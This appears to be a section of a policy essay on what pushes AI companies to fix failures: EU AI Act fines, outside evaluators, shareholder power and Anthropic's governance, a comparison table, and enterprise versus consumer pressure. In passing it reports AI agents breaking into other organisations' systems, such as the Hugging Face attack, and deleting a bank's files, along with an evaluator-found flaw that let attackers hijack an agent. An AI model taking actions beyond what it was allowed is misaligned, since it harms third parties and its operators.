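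The law allows fines of up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide sales. Based on 2025 revenue, that would be about $390 million for OpenAI and $140 million for Anthropic. If the Commission reached a decision in 2027, Anthropic's maximum would be about $1.5 billion if its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 matched the third quarter's. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so that fine would take just over 1% of it. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which would cost the company far more.

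### Outside evaluators and shareholders

Independent evaluators can find faults before customers do. In 2025, a US government testing centre found two weaknesses in ChatGPT's agent that, combined, would have let an attacker take it over about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The evaluators were experts, could demonstrate the attack and reported it privately, so OpenAI had good reason to cooperate. But they depended on OpenAI for access. Evaluators can't fine a company, and a company that dislikes their findings can give them less access next time.

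The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing gave outsiders another source of information. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has to be careful about what it leaves out. Anthropic disclosed far more about its finances than it ever had before, but Mowshowitz found it less frank about safety. He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

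Outside shareholders have little power to demand more from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, a company owned by its seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic must also balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

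This structure protects Anthropic equally from investors who want it to spend less on safety and those who want it to spend more, though either group can sell its shares. Mowshowitz thinks the trust appears to be a good governance body but not one specialising in AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

### How the channels compare

| Channel | What triggers it | Information | Power | Blind spot |
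|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families' lawsuits | Death or severe harm | Chat records, documents obtained in court | Damages, settlements | Small or gradual harms |
| State attorneys general | Harm to the state's residents, public anger | Subpoenas, complaints | Penalties, court orders | Harms that attract no attention; cases take years |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | A decision by the commissioners | Answers companies must give | None unless a case follows | Products outside the inquiry |
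| European data-protection law | Misuse of personal data | Complaints, official requests | Fines, suspension of a service | Failures that involve no personal data |
| EU platform law | Harm on a very large service | Official requests | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | Models that few consumers use |
| Business customers | Losses, unexpected bills | Logs, tests, audits | Contract terms, switching | Outsiders who can't make a claim |
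| Insurers | Claims, or fear of them | Applications, assessments | Price or refusal of cover | Harms nobody can sue over |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, suspected breaches of duty | Company reports, official requests | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, withdrawal of a model | Possibly internal research |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Company reports, whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | Most failures without death or injury |
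| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Severe safety incidents | Company reports | Up to $3 million per repeat violation | Ordinary failures |
| Independent evaluators | Usually an invitation from the company | Direct tests of the model | Expertise, publicity | Whatever the company withholds |
| Investors | Threats to the company's value | Financial filings | Selling shares, suing over misstatements | Harms that don't affect profit |

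Companies supply most of the information in this table. The main exceptions are families with chat records and businesses with logs, and both have evidence only about their own cases. Attorneys general can compel a company to hand over the rest, but they first need a reason to investigate. Hugging Face gave them one in July by publishing its account of the attack.

### Would fewer consumer users weaken the pressure?

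There is a good case that AI companies would face less public pressure to fix failures if they served mainly enterprises. Most of the public pressure on OpenAI began with consumers. Chatbot users' deaths led to the lawsuits, the letter from California and Delaware, the federal inquiry and California's law on companion chatbots. Voters who use ChatGPT can understand these harms without technical knowledge. An attorney general who sued over an error in insurance software would get much less attention, and the insurer might keep the error confidential.

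Lawsuits over harm to consumers can also cover other failures. When the eight states sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, they included the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California used a law against unfair business practices to challenge an attack on another company, arguing in part that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about safety. A company with no consumer products would make fewer public promises, so it would be harder to accuse of breaking them.

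Business buyers have better evidence than consumers and more money at stake. They can show an AI company exactly what its model did, and they can ask for a fix before renewing a contract instead of spending years in court. OpenAI, which wants more enterprise revenue, could hardly ignore a bank that found its agents deleting files. For failures that hurt the buyer, such as lost data or code that doesn't work, a move toward enterprise would probably increase the pressure to fix them.

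If consumers stopped using a model, it would no longer harm them directly, so losing their complaints about flattery or dependence would matter less. In practice, most consumers would probably keep using ChatGPT with a weaker model, and families could still sue OpenAI. But the changes they won would often be specific to chat, such as parental controls, which do nothing to stop an agent from breaking into a hospital's computers.

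The pressure would weaken most for harms that businesses cause to other people. A bank's customers can't switch the bank's AI supplier, and they may not know it has one. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. For people who can't switch suppliers, a stronger duty to report failures would probably help more than keeping a frontier model in the $20 plan, particularly if AI companies also had to tell the victims. SB 53 requires developers to report to the state, but not to notify the organisations whose systems their agents entered.
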